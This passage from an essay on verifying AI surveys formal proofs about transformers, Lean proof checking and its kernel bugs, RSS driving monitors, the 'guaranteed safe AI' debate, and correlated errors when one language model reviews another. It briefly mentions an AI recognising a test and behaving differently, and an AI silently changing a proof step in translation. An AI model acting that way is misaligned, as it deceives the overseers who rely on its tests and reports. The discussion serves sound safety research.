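| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 s |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 s |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 45 min |

The gap is already wide in the second layer of GPT-2. To reach that layer, the method approximates the earlier computation with a linear formula and estimates the remaining error from samples. The second-layer figures therefore depend on the safety factor and are not strict proofs. A strict limit on the error is available, but in a four-layer test model it was at least 75 times the estimate.

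The radii are also tiny. A change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so these certificates don't cover replacing even one word. The method can handle larger regions of a suitable shape. For BERT-tiny, the researchers built regions containing five paraphrases of a sentence and everything between them. Across three such sets, they proved that the main target was stable in 43–57% of cases for one first-layer head and 0–57% for the other.

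An attention head can be stable but unimportant. In a model with 1,218 parameters that had to find a repeated token, the head with the steadier attention contributed little. The other head's attention shifted more because it was following the content of the input. Removing the steadier head left the model fully accurate under attack at the radii tested, while removing the other reduced accuracy to 90% at the larger radii. To turn a certificate about attention into a guarantee about behaviour, an analyst would also have to prove what the rest of the model does with the head's output.

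### Duties assigned after training

The Max-of-K proofs show that an analyst can sometimes supply what is missing according to T2. Nobody designed one part of those models to select the largest number and another to copy it, but once researchers had stated these roles, they could use them to avoid most of the computation otherwise needed for the proofs.

The roles also stayed the same after retraining. Gross and colleagues developed their account on one model, and the proof with three different numbers gave similar guarantees for all 151 models. In the reordering task, the account fitted only about half of the networks, although they all had the same architecture. A proof carries over to a new model if training produces the same mechanism again, which a shared architecture doesn't ensure.

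T2 is therefore too strong as a claim about every trained network. But the exceptions so far are small models with exactly defined tasks, and narrow properties such as where one head attends. The task "output the largest number" was a complete specification before anyone looked inside the model. For most of what people want from a language model, an analyst who understood the mechanism would still need to decide what to prove.

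## Checking outputs and using redundant parts

Proofs about a transformer's internals cover only small models and narrow properties. For some tasks, engineers can instead have a small trusted program check each output before anyone relies on it, or give the same job to several different parts so that one catches another's mistakes. Both approaches need something besides a single network.

### Why a proof checker can ignore the prover

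Checking an output helps most when an answer is much harder to find than to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone given 89 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. The check is the same whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a neural network or a guess.

Proof assistants such as Lean apply this idea to mathematics. A Lean proof records every step of an argument. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step breaks one. If the kernel has no bugs, every theorem it accepts follows from Lean's axioms, no matter how large the network that wrote the proof is. T1, the premise that effort grows with the amount an analyst must treat at once, then applies to the kernel and the proof but not to the network.

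Much of the AI-written mathematics of 2026 came with proofs of this kind. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of which included Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three included Lean code. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) recounts how mathematicians rushed to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it appeared in November. They could check it without knowing anything about the model's weights.

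Checking a proof can still take a lot of computing. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. Xena reports that compiling it failed for lack of memory until it was run on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Somebody still has to read the statement

The kernel shows that a proof establishes a particular statement, but people have to decide whether it is the statement they wanted. Xena gives this example, where a, b, c and n are natural numbers:

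if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

A Lean statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in the natural numbers for n > 2 looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. But it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. People would notice this mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a theorem weaker but still true would be more dangerous, since Lean's kernel would accept its proof.

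Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

Even when a proof is machine-checked, it can be hard to tell whether the formal statement says what it should. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the important definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

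A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, report such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. An AI may replace a faulty step with one that works when it translates an argument into Lean. The theorem is then true, but readers who want to reuse the written argument can't assume that Lean has checked it.

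### When the checker has a bug

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it, although it was invalid. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had skipped a check on one kind of definition. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written by a different programmer in a different language, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the code from the kernel.

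Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile. He writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which one caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compares them to a spare car, towed on a trailer, that breaks down along with the first. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with an OpenAI cybersecurity model had found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, although these bugs turned up in a deliberate search, not in a proof that anyone was relying on.

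Lean's developers have since verified a checker. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. It rules out programming mistakes in con-leche but not in the compiler that turns it into a running program, so Breitner also used AI to produce a version in another language, Rust. The two versions use different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug, and the developers rely on this difference where the proof doesn't apply.

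### Controllers with a verified fallback

A monitor can check each steering command from a driving network against a rule that somebody has proved safe, even though the network can't supply a mathematical proof with each command. In one such arrangement, the Simplex architecture, a complicated controller normally drives and a simple, verified one stands by. The monitor allows a command only if the simple controller could still keep the car safe afterwards. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. By induction, the simple controller can always keep the car safe, even if the complicated one gives terrible commands.

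A rule for such a monitor comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye. Their *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* introduces Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. For a car following another, RSS requires a gap of at least

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

Here v is the speed of the following car and w the speed of the car in front. The following car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at B at most. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, ρ is 1 second, and a, b and B are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the following car covers 21 metres before braking and about 48 metres while braking, and the car in front stops after 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least about 44 metres, and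 the following car has to respond as soon as the gap gets any smaller.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that cars obeying the rule don't collide in the direction of travel. The proof depends on the numbers being right. If worn brakes can slow a car at only 3 metres per second squared, the gap has to be about 77 metres. The researchers also derived monitors from the model, which check whether simulated cars behave as the model assumes.

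RSS is meant only to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It can't prevent every accident, because a car hemmed in by traffic can't escape if the cars around it swerve into it. Any monitor also needs data on where the other cars are. If it uses the same list of objects as the planner, it will miss any pedestrian who isn't on the list.

### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want similar guarantees for AI in general. They propose combining three components:

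- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

They argue that tests alone can't give enough assurance, because an attacker may find a dangerous input that the testers missed, and an AI might recognise a test and behave differently. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory has since helped reduce the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

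Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, argues that people could use even an AI they don't trust by giving it a precise specification for a program or chip and asking for a design and a Lean proof that the design meets the specification. They would then only have to check the proof.

#### Can a proof cover the physical world?

Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, while the harms people fear happen in the physical world. In his example, engineers used formal verification to show that software bugs wouldn't make NASA's Perseverance lander fail. But one analysis he cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to a Mars mission to software, and the proof didn't address the rest.

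Omohundro replies that engineers already have reliable models of many physical systems and know where those models apply. He says they could write their rules for safe bridges in Lean and require a proof that each new design follows them. Another participant answers that these rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand, and that a hostile designer could look for a bridge that satisfied every rule and still collapsed.

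Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, and wants more detailed models. He mentions Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly accesses some memory cells to flip bits in neighbouring ones. A proof that treats memory as perfect ones and zeros would miss this attack, so he wants to model the underlying electrical effects. Each more detailed model accounts for some effects that the previous one missed, but people still need evidence that it matches the hardware.

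The two also disagree about machines that make DNA. Dickson says proving a sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on an entire human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Omohundro answers that the machine wouldn't have to evaluate sequences if it made only those digitally signed by a regulator. It could also erase its cryptographic keys if someone tampered with it.

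This version looks much more feasible, because the proof would cover only the lock. People would still have to decide which sequences are dangerous, as they do now. They would also need to know that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, which Dickson thinks would take intensive physical inspection.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the developer of a widely used software-testing library, makes a related criticism in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, since someone must then show that the model matches the world. He would rather study the threats directly. He also thinks that networks with billions of weights are far too large to verify. That is a good reason not to verify the whole network, but it doesn't apply to checking outputs, which doesn't require examining the weights.

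Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software. He doubts that such tools could replace more general AI, partly because machine learning does some jobs better. He also points out that anyone can turn a tool into an agent with a short loop that repeatedly queries it for an action and carries that action out.

Omohundro's strongest examples are software, chips and locks, where people can specify exactly what they want. Dickson also expects formal verification to remain useful for finding bugs in code. The disagreement is greatest over broad goals such as preventing harm to people. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds have the better case there, because nobody has a suitable specification or world model.

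### How often two parts fail together

Redundancy can help even without a specification, because a system can detect that two parts' outputs differ without determining which is right. This comparison works only if the parts don't make the same mistake at the same time.

Suppose two parts, or channels, each fail on 1 in 10,000 inputs. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1 in 100 million. But if 1% of the inputs that make one channel fail also make the other fail, both fail on 1 in a million, a hundred times as often.

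Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the channels fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ now stands for the correlation between their failures, both fail with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

| Correlation | Both channels fail (each fails on 1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01 | About 1 in a million |
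| 0.1 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 |

The last row describes two identical programs that receive identical inputs. The second program only protects against faults such as a broken chip. Uniformity therefore has a drawback that doesn't appear in a proof. In a fleet of identical robotaxis, one contract can cover every car, but the cars also share any undiscovered flaw.

Correlation also reduces the benefit of improving the parts. If each channel becomes ten times more reliable, independent channels fail together a hundred times less often, but channels with a correlation of 0.01 fail together only about ten times less often.

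Channels written by different people can still fail together. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that people had written separately from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different programmers can make similar mistakes on the harder problems.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

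Language models also tend to share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The random rate is easy to exceed, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the rest.

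On the larger leaderboard, sharing a base architecture raised models' agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by about 7. More accurate models also agreed more when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different base architectures. Most language models are transformers, so these results give little evidence of how much a radically different kind of system would help.

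Shared errors are a problem when one model reviews another's work, as in the revenue assistant. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same one. The bias was especially strong when the judge and the model it was judging came from the same company or had the same architecture.

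Choosing a reviewer from another model family may help less than developers expect. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true, and used simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

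The formula shows how this can happen. If two models each accept 15% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 6.8% of false claims get past both. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, whose errors have a correlation of 0.26 with those of the remaining model, reduces this to 5.6%. If the replacement instead accepts 20% of false claims at the same correlation, the figure is 6.7%, almost as high as with the original pair. A less similar reviewer is therefore worth using only if it is accurate enough.

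Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. For the models' written answers, this method detected 30% to 78% of the false claims that both accepted, after a correction for their tendency to say yes. It can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

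Checking outputs with a different kind of tool avoids more of these problems. A proof checker doesn't rely on what a language model has learned about mathematics, and an interpreter that calculates a growth rate won't repeat a model's arithmetic error. These tools can still have bugs, but their bugs have little to do with where the model tends to fail. They can check only the parts of a task that somebody can specify, which excludes many of the judgments that developers want a second model to review.

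### What redundancy saves in a self-driving car

Mobileye's 2017 paper uses redundancy to argue for separating perception from planning. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and Mobileye's researchers think the public would expect a self-driving car to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that rate, one fatality per billion hours, would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are less than 1% of that.

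Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that any change to the planner would mean restarting the test, because other drivers respond to what the car does. Simulation doesn't solve this, because a simulator may predict one planner's accident rate perfectly and still fail to show how people would react to a strange manoeuvre that only the next planner makes.

They therefore propose checking the planner against RSS and testing perception separately. Perception hardly affects the scene it observes, so engineers can test it on recordings and reuse those recordings after changing the planner. They say about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough with redundant sensors.

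If two independent perception systems each fail once in about 32,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Showing with 95% confidence that one system fails no more than once in 32,000 hours takes roughly 95,000 hours without a failure, about three times as long.

The saving depends almost entirely on the two systems failing independently. If their failures had a correlation of just 0.01, both would fail together about once in 3 million hours, more than 300 times as often as the target allows. Recordings of 100,000 hours would contain only about three failures of each system, too few to rule out such a correlation. Engineers would have to use the design to argue that the failures are independent, for example because a camera and a radar work on different physical principles. Fog may blind a camera without affecting radar, but an unusual object could confuse both,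 particularly if similar networks interpret their signals.

The 100,000-hour figure is therefore Mobileye's claim about its own approach. The more recent arguments by Waymo for separate onboard checks and by Tesla for tuning one network as a whole also come from companies defending their products. Neither argument shows how often the parts of either system would fail together.

Training a self-driving system as a single network may make it drive better but also make its redundancy harder to demonstrate. The network can use one sensor to make up for another's weaknesses, but a flaw in the network can affect how it uses all of them, so an engineer can't test the sensors as separate channels and multiply their failure rates. A second copy of the network would have the same flaw, and a different network trained on the same data would probably share many of the first one's mistakes. A simpler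 obstacle detector with its own sensor could provide a more independent check, but the system would no longer be uniform.
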